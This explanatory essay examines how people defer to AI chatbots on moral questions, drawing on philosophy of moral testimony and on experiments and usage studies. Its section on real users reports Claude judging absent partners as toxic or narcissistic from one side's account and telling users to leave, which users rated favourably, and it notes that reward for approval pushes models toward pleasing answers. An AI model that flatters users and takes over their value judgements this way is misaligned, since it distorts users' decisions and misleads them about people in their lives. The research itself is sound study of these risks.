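# Chains of moral deference from people to AI systems trained on people's words

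## What is a chain of moral deference?

Moral deference means adopting a moral belief largely because someone said so, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Children defer to their parents, believers defer to their priests, and some people now defer to AI chatbots. A chatbot gets its moral outlook from text and ratings that other people produced. A chain of moral deference forms when a user takes the chatbot's answer on trust, because the belief then passes from those people through the chatbot to the user.

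A man promises to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers that he could get $300 for it online. He asks a chatbot what he should do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used this dilemma in an experiment, for which OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote fluent advice for each side. The case for keeping his word was that doing so builds trust and his uncle's gratitude would mean more to him than the money. The case for taking the $300 was that the extra $100 could go towards his education or a better computer, and his uncle would probably understand.

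Suppose the man gets the first kind of reply and comes to believe that he should sell to his uncle. The reply is moral testimony, a statement that something is right, wrong, good or bad, offered to be believed. Whether he has deferred to it depends on why he keeps the belief. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of someone's believing it. A person who forms a belief because of advice may stop relying on the advice once he sees the point for himself, and then he is no longer deferring. As a rough test, the man was deferring if he would reverse his belief after asking again tomorrow and getting the opposite answer.

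Deference is pure when testimony is the only ground for a belief, as it would be if the whole reply were "Sell to your uncle". It is partial when the person also has other grounds. Some philosophers use the word "deference" only when testimony overrides all of a person's other grounds, but Landes and colleagues use it whenever testimony carries considerable weight. The broader usage suits chatbots better because most people already have some opinion when they ask a question about promises.

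Howell also distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action. The man might sell to his uncle because the chatbot recommended it, without deciding whether the recommendation was right. His behaviour alone would not show whether he had also deferred in belief.

### Why trusting someone on morals looks odd

A driver whose mechanic tells her that the head gasket has failed will normally believe it, and nobody thinks less of her for it. She cannot see the fault herself and does not need to. Suppose she also believes that eating meat is wrong, and when a guest asks why, she says that a friend told her so. Most people would expect her to give a further reason.

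Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, starts from the same example and identifies what is odd about it. Nobody objects if the driver trusts her friend on a factual matter, such as whether animals can suffer, or if she asks for moral advice and assesses it critically. People become uneasy when she takes the moral conclusion itself on trust. Curtis, in an introductory essay also titled *Moral Testimony*, considers "a colleague told me" as an answer to "why do you believe that?". That answer is enough for the belief that it is raining, but it can't be the final answer for the belief that eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry between moral and factual testimony.

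Pessimists about moral testimony hold that moral deference is defective in a way that deference on ordinary facts is not. One popular explanation, developed furthest by Hills, is that the person who defers lacks moral understanding, which is the ability to see and explain why a moral claim is true and to judge similar cases accordingly. Pessimism is usually milder than its name suggests. Howell, a pessimist, thinks that young children must defer, that a sociopath often should, and that an ordinary adult may do better to defer than to risk acting wrongly. He claims only that something of value is missing when the adult defers.

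Optimists deny that moral deference has any special defect. Karen Jones gives the example, which Hills retells, of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. The women around him spot it well, but he often cannot follow their reasons even when they explain them. Jones thinks, plausibly, that he should take their word for it. Another optimist, Paulina Sliwa, challenges the meat example. She argues that because people dispute whether eating meat is wrong, nobody can reasonably expect to find a reliable judge of it, and that trusting one person's word on any disputed question would look just as careless.

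Howell replies to arguments of this kind that someone who believed only on another's word that torturing people for fun is wrong would strike us as worse off than the person who defers about meat, even though almost everybody agrees about torture. Sliwa can answer that the person's ignorance disturbs us, and that asking is a good way to cure it. She seems to be right about torture. The laptop case is different, because it is not a major public controversy and a man who hesitates over it is not missing a basic moral truth. A competent adult could probably work it out in a few minutes, and many people would see little harm if he asked a sensible aunt instead. So the intuition behind pessimism may be weakest for small everyday questions and strongest for the large ones that philosophers often use as examples.

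### Google Morals

The best-known thought experiment on the subject, by Howell, predates ChatGPT by a decade. Howell does not know the streets of New York well, so he follows Google Maps on his phone, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines a second app, Google Morals. The user types in a moral question, such as how to weigh a tasty steak against the suffering of an animal, and the app answers immediately. Depending on this app does bother him.

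He imagines a user of the app, Gary the Googler, who wants to do right but does not trust his own intuitions. Gary lacks the patience for moral theory, and he fears that even after years of study he might end up sophisticated and convincing but still wrong. So he looks up every moral question he meets and acts on the app's answer.

Howell meant the Google Morals case to rule out an obvious explanation of the asymmetry, that moral deference looks odd only because reliable moral advisers are hard to identify and people who offer moral advice may want to manipulate us. Neither problem need arise with the app. Howell argues that even if we knew it was reliable, something would still be less than ideal about a person who simply deferred to it. He makes the same point with a case that involves no second person. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should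 probably believe it again. But if he has also lost his moral views and learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it.

Howell concludes that the fault lies in the person, not in the act of deferring. Gary may do the right thing every time, but a belief he has looked up need not connect with his feelings, his desires or his other beliefs, and so it does not express his character. This argument depends on the reader sharing some of Howell's unease about Gary, and a determined optimist about moral deference may not share it.

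Howell thinks that how troubling the deference is depends on what the person defers about. If the man with the laptop asks only whether second-hand prices are likely to fall, he is relying on factual expertise, which is harmless. If he explains that he cares about his word but also needs the money, and asks how to balance the two, he is using the chatbot as a calculator for values he already holds. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so when the person cannot tell whose values shaped the answer. The worst case is when someone takes on a value he did not have before. A man who types in only the facts of the sale and asks what to do has left the weighing to the machine, and he will usually have no idea whose values determined the result.

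Google Morals doesn't help with that last problem, because Howell didn't need to explain where the app's answers came from. The app is also guaranteed to be correct, unlike any chatbot. GPT-4o wrote fluent advice for both sides of the laptop dilemma, and the two passages cannot both be correct about what the man should do. Any problem with relying on a perfect app presumably applies to relying on a chatbot too, and the chatbot also makes mistakes.

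### From writers and raters to the user

Each link in the chain passes a moral belief from one person or model to another. The shortest chain has two links, one from the writers and raters to the model and one from the model to the user.

The writers' words enter the chain at pre-training, when developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting how passages in a very large body of text continue. Nobody needs to mark which passages are morally sound. Even so, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that researchers can identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, which suggests that the model learns moral abstractions from the statistics of the text alone.

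The raters are involved in post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and developers then optimise it for preferences, for instance by training it to favour the better of two candidate answers. The preferences may come from human raters or from other AI systems. If they come from other AI systems, the chain has an extra link.

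This later stage uses far less text but can matter a good deal. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, examined the training of two openly documented model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, to find where models get their stock statements about their own minds. The usual denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the small set of example dialogues. The paper did not examine moral advice, but if that works in a similar way, the people who shape how a chatbot talks about morality may be far fewer than the people whose writing it learned from.

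The raters' contribution is also uncertain. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that a reward for approval trains a model towards approval. It trains the model towards truth only so far as the raters can check the answers, for example against records or test results. There is no record to look up for a question about a broken promise, so the rating can be no better than the rater's own moral judgement, and may be worse if the rater just liked the tone.

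Treating the transfer from writers to model as a kind of testimony is an assumption. Someone who complained on a forum about a cousin who went back on a deal was not advising strangers about laptops, and the model may produce a verdict that no single writer ever asserted. According to Reynolds, a model trained on text inherits statistical patterns from the human practice of telling each other things, but training preserves no general connection to who said what or to any current way of checking it.

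Philosophers also dispute the hand-over from model to user. According to Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, the accepted theories commonly reject the idea that a speaking device can testify. They tend to require something that machines seem to lack, such as beliefs, intentions or responsibility for what they assert. The alternative is to class a chatbot as an instrument that people read, like a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests looking instead at how the user treats the output. A user who accepts it at face value is treating the chatbot as a testifier, and one who interprets it first is treating the chatbot as an instrument. On this view, the man with the laptop defers if he reads "keep your promise" and believes it. If he reads the same words as a sign of what most people would think, he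 is using the chatbot as an instrument for gauging opinion.

Most of these doubts need not rule out a chain, because deference does not strictly require testimony. Howell imagines a brain scanner that reveals what another person thinks about a moral question. Someone who adopted that belief would be deferring, though nobody had told them anything. A chain does require that the man's belief depend on what the writers and raters thought about promises. If they had thought differently, the model would have answered differently, and he would now believe something else. If deference must be to somebody's belief, and the model has no beliefs, then he can only be deferring to the writers and raters.

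### Verdicts, reasons and questions

Suppose a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle and asks a chatbot whether he should. He can take three things from the reply: a verdict, such as that he should sell to his uncle; a reason, such as that his uncle may have stopped looking for a laptop because of the promise; and a question to think about, such as how he would explain to his uncle why he sold it to someone else. He defers to the chatbot only if he takes the verdict on trust.

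If the man takes the reason, he can check it against what he knows. Perhaps his uncle did stop looking, or perhaps he has two laptops already. He could do this even if he thought the chatbot worthless as a judge. Landes and colleagues point out that one can rationally learn from a good reason even when it comes from a suspected liar. If he takes the question, he still has to find his own answer. Some ethicists would like artificial advisers to engage users in this kind of Socratic dialogue.

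The categories are harder to separate in practice. Reasons contain factual claims, which a user may accept without checking. The advice to take the $300 included the claim that the uncle would probably understand, although GPT-4o had no information about him beyond the few lines of the dilemma. A user may also defer partially, by relying on the chatbot to weigh the reasons. The man may see for himself that his promise matters but believe only on the chatbot's word that it matters more than $100. Since most replies mix verdicts with reasons, the text of a conversation often won't show whether the user deferred.

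### Three worries about the chain

One worry is that the man may end up with a correct belief about his laptop without understanding why it is correct. He would then be no better prepared to decide what to do when he has promised a friend a lift and gets a better invitation. Any adviser can leave him in that position, but in a chain of deference the adviser may have no understanding of the reasons to pass on, even if the man asks for them.

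A chain of moral deference can also remove independent checks. An independent check is a second judgement whose errors come from a different source than the first's. If a man doubts a chatbot's answer and asks his sister, she may catch a mistake. But if she got her view from the same chatbot, her agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right, because their errors will tend to be correlated, meaning that they go wrong on the same questions.

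The remaining worry is convergence, in which moral opinions across a population become less varied. If millions of people take their dilemmas to a few similar systems, their opinions could drift towards the answers those systems tend to give. Convergence could happen even without deference, because people who take only the reasons and weigh them carefully may still come to agree if they all hear the same reasons.

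## Do people defer to AI systems on moral questions?

A change of mind after advice does not show deference, because it could have other causes. Suppose the man with the laptop is leaning towards taking the $300, reads a chatbot's advice to keep his promise, and changes his mind. He may have deferred to the chatbot, or he may have noticed a consideration he had missed or thought about the question for another minute. If he is taking part in an experiment, he may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

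Better evidence comes from changing one part of the advice and keeping the rest. Researchers can keep the wording and change the adviser. People who rely on the adviser's word should be less influenced by an adviser they think is bad, but a reason is equally good whoever gives it. Researchers can also keep the verdict and remove the reasons. If people respond only to reasons, a bare verdict should not change their views. Landes and colleagues used both methods in three experiments.

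### Changing the adviser

For the first experiment they recruited 202 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 189 who passed an attention check. Each person read six everyday dilemmas between self-interest and someone else's interests. One was the laptop sale, and another was whether to skip a birthday party, after agreeing to go, because a favourite band was playing. After each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice, which was always selfish for some of them and always generous for the others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy.

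Participants marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one). Those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who had read generous advice, even though participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, against 79 for the generous advice. The label made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100).

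The experiment was too imprecise to establish that the philosopher and ChatGPT were equally persuasive. The estimated difference between their effects was about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction, so one adviser could have been much more influential than the other.

The second experiment, with 490 people, was a harder test. Participants first judged one of two dilemmas, about the laptop sale or a used car, mixed in with five others. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be very useful to some participants and to give the others advice that looked useful but wasn't. When someone asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges, participants saw their original dilemma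 again with one of the sensible passages from the first experiment, which they believed AdviceAI had just written.

Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useful version of AdviceAI 38 and the useless version −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. But a history of useless advice did not make AdviceAI less influential. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart with the useful version and about 29 points apart with the useless one. The 5-point difference could easily be chance, but given the margin of error, the useless history probably reduced AdviceAI's influence by no more than about 5 points, if at all. This makes the result much better evidence than the comparison between ChatGPT and the philosopher.

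This seems to count against deference, because people who were taking AdviceAI's word should have stopped after the potted plants. The obvious alternative is that the reasons in the final passage persuaded them. But participants might also have been judging AdviceAI one reply at a time. Reading the sensible passage did much to restore their opinion of the useless version, raising its average rating from −33 to about 1.

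### Taking away the reasons

The third experiment, with 663 people, was meant to distinguish between these explanations. All participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and got selfish advice about the final dilemma. Some saw the original passage with its reasons. Others saw only a recommendation to choose the selfish option, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The rest saw a recommendation with absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

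The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between its effect and that of the passage with good reasons. The absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points towards the generous option.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly. In their view, people check the advice for obvious faults and follow it if it "seems good enough". They compare this to how people use AI-written code, which they might check only enough to see that it probably won't backfire. This would explain why AdviceAI's history made no difference, why good reasons added so little, and why absurd reasons ruined the effect.

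The account is plausible, but the third experiment supports some parts of it better than others. One problem is that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The published averages imply that people moved roughly 10 points when they saw good reasons and 7 when they saw none. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 7 points. At the top of that range, good reasons would double the effect of a recommendation.

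There was also no group that answered the dilemma twice without advice. This mattered little in the second experiment, because any drift in people's answers would have affected the selfish and generous conditions alike. In the third experiment all the advice was selfish, so we don't know where people would have ended up on their own. The 14-point gap between the bare recommendation and the absurd reasons is solid, but we don't know how much each contributed to it. The bare recommendation may have made people more selfish while the absurd reasons made them more generous. Or people who answer twice may drift towards generosity anyway, in which case the absurd reasons had little effect and the bare recommendation had more than it seems. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire, and they advise caution about it.

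Selfish advice raises a further difficulty because participants may already have known the reasons for it, such as $300 being more than $200. If so, repeating those reasons would add little, even for people who respond well to reasons. The recommendation alone might then have acted as permission to do something that already tempted them. A defender of the deference reading can reply that participants also knew those reasons when they gave their first answer, so the recommendation must have contributed something. I think this reply works for selfish advice, but it might not apply to generous advice, because people are less likely to have the reasons for it in mind already.

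The later experiments probably overstate how far advice moves people on everyday dilemmas in general. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and used-car dilemmas partly because the advice had clearly shifted opinion on them in the first experiment, which it had done for only three of the six dilemmas. Even then, the average answer in the third experiment stayed on the generous side of the scale after selfish advice, at about 17. The advice seems mostly to have adjusted people's opinions rather than reversed them, which is partial deference at most. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may write more persuasive reasons, but that would hardly change the effect of a recommendation given without reasons.

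On a cautious reading, an AI system's recommendation by itself has some influence on how people answer small moral questions, as long as nothing about it looks ridiculous. How much good reasons add to that influence is still an open question.

### Life-and-death dilemmas

Earlier work used the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people pre-written ChatGPT advice on such dilemmas, and the participants' judgements shifted towards the advice. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its participants read static text and, as Landes and colleagues point out, few people ever face such a decision.

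The same three researchers returned to the question in *Justification optional* (2026), which serves as an independent check on the AdviceAI result. They gave participants a single sacrificial dilemma and a supposed screenshot of ChatGPT 3.5 offering a recommendation, either alone or with a short justification. According to Landes and colleagues, the justification again made no difference to how persuasive the advice was. The experiment did not include absurd reasons or control for the length of the text. Still, it is reassuring that two teams got the same result with such different dilemmas, which makes the result less likely to depend on the temptation of an extra $100.

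An experiment in Moscow, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies of conformity, which test whether a participant goes along with actors who all give the same wrong answer. The researchers assigned 165 people to a control group, which answered alone, or to one of three test groups. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six actors and answered after most of them. In the AI group, participants heard a robotic voice that they took to be an AI system. In the AI-reasoning group, the voice added a sentence or two of moral philosophy to each answer. Both voices were recordings that an assistant played.

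Venerina and colleagues gave all participants eighteen trolley-type dilemmas. On twelve of them, the human actors or the AI voice gave answers that went against the usual moral norms. The researchers report that participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the human majority, and clearly less to the AI that gave only answers, which suggests that the reasons made a large difference.

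It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because the measure of conformity is confusing. Venerina and colleagues derived a set of "predicted" answers from the control group and counted closeness to those answers as conformity. But they also say they wrote the scripted answers to oppose the control group's. If the predicted answers were just the control group's answers, closeness would indicate resistance to the script, and the ranking would be reversed. Their methods section describes a much simpler measure, the share of scripted answers a participant agreed with, but the main comparison does not use it.

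Even if the ranking is right, it could still fit with the idea that people accept advice that seems good enough. The voice gave answers that most participants would have found wrong, so an answer without reasons may not have seemed good enough, even though a laptop recommendation without reasons would. Adding a little philosophy may have made the same answer seem acceptable. Nobody has tested this directly, and the robotic voice might instead have put people off until it showed some sign of thinking.

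Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people were agreeing with the actors out loud and disagreeing on paper. The figure was 2.6% in the AI-reasoning group and 0.8% in the AI group. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons had really changed people's minds. But people who ignored the AI would also give matching answers, and the researchers themselves report that the AI group, which had the fewest mismatches, was the least influenced.

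### What people say about trusting AI advice

The interviews from the Moscow experiment tell us more about how the influence felt. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each test group and kept 57 of the recordings. People who had heard only the AI's answers tended to dismiss it as undertrained, and one called it a soulless machine. Some who had heard its reasons were more impressed. One participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did and admitted getting something of a hint from it, but still felt the decision was entirely their own.

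Participants in the third AdviceAI experiment mostly said that the advice had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was itself a reason to change them. They also reported rethinking their answers more when the advice came with good reasons than when it came with none, but the answers themselves did not clearly differ between the two cases. Krügel and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that people underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. Self-reports are therefore a poor measure of whether people defer to chatbots.

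People's stated distrust of AI moral advisers is a poor guide to how much those advisers influence them. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, found that people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when the advice was identical. When people rate the advice itself, AI systems can do better than a human expert. The philosopher in the first experiment by Landes and colleagues had a similar advantage in ratings but no detectable advantage in influence. Someone can sincerely say that they wouldn't trust a machine on morals and still change their answer after reading its recommendation.

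The distrust may not last, either. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, worry that people will take a machine's intelligence as a sign of its moral goodness. More capable current models do tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer could skip. A user who trusted a model because it was intelligent would be right about many current models for the wrong reason, and would have no warning when an intelligent model lacked that training.

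Distrust could still stop people from asking chatbots moral questions in the first place. None of the experiments could test this, because the researchers gave everyone the advice.

### Asking for moral verdicts in real life

Moral and personal questions make up a small share of chatbot use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that about 40% of conversations in a sample from December 2025 involved software development, while relationships and lifestyle made up less than about 8%. Not all of the relationship and lifestyle conversations would involve moral advice, and some moral questions would fall under other headings, such as health or work.

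People who ask AI models moral questions will usually get some kind of answer. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, used an AI model to generate 690 questions about minor quarrels with partners, coworkers and others, each with a request for a judgement such as "Was I wrong?". They put the questions to four models, and none refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong. So whether users get a verdict they can defer to depends partly on which model they ask. Because the questions were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often real people ask them.

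The best evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Anthropic's figures. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations so that no researcher had to see them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

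Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a single transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who delegate moral judgements to the AI.

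They graded this potential by severity, and Anthropic gives a rate for each level. In mild cases, about 1 conversation in 70, the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say. In moderate cases, about 1 in 210, the user regularly relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong. In severe cases, about 1 in 2,100, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

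Together, these come to about 1 conversation in 50, a rough estimate of how often users sought Claude's opinion on a question of values at all. Moderate and severe cases together come to about 1 in 190. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, that rate would mean about half a million such conversations every day.

Users in these conversations asked questions like "am I wrong?" and "who is right?", and they seldom pushed back on the answer. The most common verdicts were about a person's character, usually that of someone in the user's life. In the severe cases about romantic relationships, Claude called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them, and some users appeared to end relationships on that basis. Ending a relationship is far more consequential than moving a slider by 7 points. The moral question also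 differs from the laptop dilemma, because Claude was judging an absent person from one side's account of the quarrel.

Users seemed to like these exchanges. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In the same data, the various kinds of disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, though the cause might be a change in who chose to leave ratings. Single transcripts can't show whether such conversations permanently change a user's values.

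### How far to trust the figures

The rates depend on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that graded the conversations. To check its grades, Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model matched the person exactly on 74% of the ratings and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is a loose standard, because there were only four levels and confusing mild with moderate is enough to change the estimates considerably. Because only one person labelled the conversations, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

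A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had already filtered out most of the conversations as irrelevant. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. False alarms matter too, since even a few per thousand conversations would outnumber the real cases in a category as rare as 1 in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

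Even with perfect grading, the categories would not exactly match moral deference. Someone who asks a single question about a broken promise and believes the answer has deferred, but might count as a mild case or not at all. A user who asks for verdicts all day might not be deferring, but collecting opinions to argue with. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deference from disempowerment, because a user can defer to a verdict that happens to fit their own values.

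The researchers detected no cases in the December sample where a user had actually made a value judgement at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. They could not find a clear example to test that part of the classifier, which relied on signs such as a user expressing regret in the same conversation. It would have missed a user who adopted Claude's verdict and remained happy with it.

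## What is lost when a moral verdict is passed on twice?

A chatbot's moral verdict is already second-hand, so someone who defers to it may lose more understanding than someone who defers to a friend who worked out the answer herself. Whether they do depends on what moral understanding is and how people acquire it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills gives the most detailed account, a version of which appears in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Suppose the man with the laptop should sell to his uncle because his uncle is relying on the promise. By Hills's standard, the man understands this only if he believes both the verdict and the reason and has six abilities. He must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in his own words, work out the verdict when given only the reason, and supply the reason when given only the verdict. He must also be able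 to do the last two in similar cases, such as when he has promised a friend a lift.

Memorising the phrase "because you promised" might be enough for the first few of these. It won't help much if he learns that his uncle lied about needing a laptop, or if the promise was a joke over dinner. For those cases, he has to understand why the promise mattered.

Hearing the reason is therefore not always enough for understanding. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, gives the example of Emily, an ethics scholar who tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter trusts her, so he knows why plagiarism is wrong. But if he can't see how copying words can be stealing when the author still has them, he doesn't understand why it is wrong. A chatbot that adds reasons to its verdict can leave a user in Peter's position.

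Hills argues that testimony usually can't supply the missing abilities, because they are more like know-how than information. It is hard to learn to swim from a description. On her view, people learn to handle moral reasons much as they learn to swim, through practice.

The abilities matter to Hills partly because they help people judge correctly in new circumstances, and partly because they let people do the right thing for the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a friend told him to has done nothing wrong and may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes the act right. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks someone who follows moral advice can be acting for good reasons, just as a patient has a good reason to take a medicine her doctor recommends. Hills worries that this comparison blurs the difference between the doctor, who responds to the facts about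 the drug, and the patient, who responds to the doctor.

Someone with all six abilities may still lack part of moral understanding. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) points out that a person can explain why something is the case without grasping how it bears on what to do. The man might explain faultlessly why breaking promises is wrong and still list the laptop online, without seeing that his explanation counts against doing so.

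Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that testimony is as limited as Hills thinks. He argues that the abilities result from understanding and are not part of it, as when someone can explain climate change because she understands it. If so, testimony might pass on the understanding, and the abilities would follow. He also denies that abilities always take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge whether meat is done by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb, which gets firmer as they touch more fingers to the thumb. Anyone who hears this can do it the first time.

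Hazlett sets moral cases aside, and the meat test doesn't easily apply to them. The test reduces a judgement to one comparison that anybody can make by pressing a muscle, but there is no similar physical test for how much a promise weighs against $100.

Some moral explanations are easy to understand, though. Croce borrows a distinction between easy and difficult understanding from Kenneth Boyd. If a friend says he has to leave Rome today because he is going to a wedding in London tomorrow, you understand why as soon as you understand the words. Similarly, if Peter already has the idea of intellectual property, Emily's one sentence may be all he needs to understand.

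The laptop dilemma is surely fairly easy. Nearly every adult knows what it is like when someone backs out of a deal, so a sentence about the uncle relying on the promise could be enough. The argument from practice is more convincing for children and for hard questions, such as whether to give up a job to look after a parent.

In a 2019 paper, Hills distinguishes teaching by transmission, where the learner takes the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, where the learner comes to know the thing first-hand. Telling the man that he should sell to his uncle is transmission if he simply believes it. Asking him how he would explain the other sale to his uncle, and letting him reach the verdict himself, is propagation.

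Users can think through the reasons in a chatbot's reply or simply defer to its verdict. It would be rash to assume that most think through the reasons, since good reasons did not clearly make advice more persuasive in the AdviceAI experiment.

### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa, the optimist who challenged the meat-eating example, thinks Hills's account is too narrow. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa 2017) argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. One of its examples, which Croce discusses, is Julie, an honest, caring and kind person who reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. Asked to explain herself, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do. She fails Hills's test, but Sliwa thinks she clearly understands a great deal and merely can't put it into words.

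Sliwa also mentions people with the opposite problem, moral philosophers who reason well about fairness but keep missing the gender inequality in front of them.

On this view, understanding a particular moral claim is a matter of how much one knows about why it is true. Emily knows more than Peter does about why plagiarism is wrong, including which explanations are mistaken and how plagiarism differs from copyright infringement. If she told him enough of this, he would understand too. So testimony can build understanding piece by piece, and the man with the laptop could gain some from an informative enough reply.

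Croce objects that facts may not help someone who can't connect them. A patient can learn from her doctor that acid reflux makes asthma worse, and hear the mechanism described in detail, without seeing how one leads to the other. This seems right about medicine, but the objection has less force in morals when the facts concern familiar things like promises, because people can usually connect those facts themselves.

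Croce notes that Hills and Sliwa both expect a good moral adviser to have moral understanding. For Hills this includes being able to explain, but for Sliwa it needn't. Julie could be an excellent guide for people who watch how she behaves, but would be a poor choice for someone who wants reasons.

A chatbot may be almost the reverse of Julie. It can explain a verdict at any length, and it may often give sensible verdicts in similar cases, which covers much of Hills's list. So it doesn't obviously fail her test, unless it has no moral beliefs. Sliwa's test could be harder to pass, because she thinks first-hand experience is important for gaining moral understanding, and a chatbot has presumably never had anyone break a promise to it. On either account, fluent explanations don't settle whether a chatbot has moral understanding, because GPT-4o could produce them for both sides of the laptop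 dilemma.

Despite these differences, Hills and Sliwa can agree about a man who hears only "sell to your uncle" and believes it. Hills would say he lacks the abilities, and Sliwa would say he knows too little about why the verdict is true.

### Three advisers

The man could ask any of three advisers, and all of them would tell him to sell to his uncle. Ruth has thought about promises and knows why this one matters. Owen read an advice column about a similar case and would repeat its verdict, but he has forgotten the columnist's reasons. The third is a chatbot, which would give the verdict with a paragraph of reasons.

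The chain from Ruth to the man has one link. The chain through Owen has two, because the belief goes from the columnist to Owen and then to the man. The chain through the chatbot has at least two, because the belief starts with the writers and raters.

If the man purely defers, he ends up with the right belief but can't explain it, whichever of them he asks. He gains none of Ruth's understanding because he takes only her verdict. The loss of understanding is complete after one link, so further links can't add to it.

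The order of the links matters more than their number, because what the man gains depends on the last link and what he does with it. If the columnist persuades Owen with reasons but Owen passes on only the verdict, the man still doesn't understand. If Owen took the verdict on trust but the man sees the point for himself when he hears it, the man understands as well as if he had asked Ruth.

It isn't clear that anything is lost at a single link, either. If the man had no idea why the promise mattered, he didn't lose any understanding by being given a verdict. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but denies that this shows they would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Knowing the answer may even help them understand, just as a student can check the answer in the back of a textbook and then work out why it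 is right. Hills similarly allows that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards good judgement.

However, a student who always checks the back of the book may never learn to do the problems. Similarly, if moral abilities come from practice, the man misses a chance to practise each time he hands over a dilemma. This loss grows with the number of questions he hands over, whatever the length of the chain. Having a chatbot on his phone might well lead him to hand over more, but so would having Ruth to ask, if she were patient enough.

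Like Howell, Hills thinks that some people do better to defer than to practise making moral judgements themselves. She compares them to someone who shouldn't copy a temperate person by having one glass of wine, because they won't be able to stop there.

Understanding can't be lost twice, but each person in a long chain can still leave out a little more of what the next would need to think the question through. The columnist might have written that you should keep such a promise unless the other person has made new arrangements or you urgently need the money. Owen remembers only that you should keep it. If the man passes this on to his sister, she may hear that you should never back out of a sale.

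Chatbots are less prone to this than Owen. The text they learn from contains many reasons and exceptions, and a reply may restore some that people like Owen have dropped. But the man probably can't recover the source from a chatbot. Owen can send him to the column, whereas training doesn't generally preserve who held a view or why.

### Asking a follow-up question

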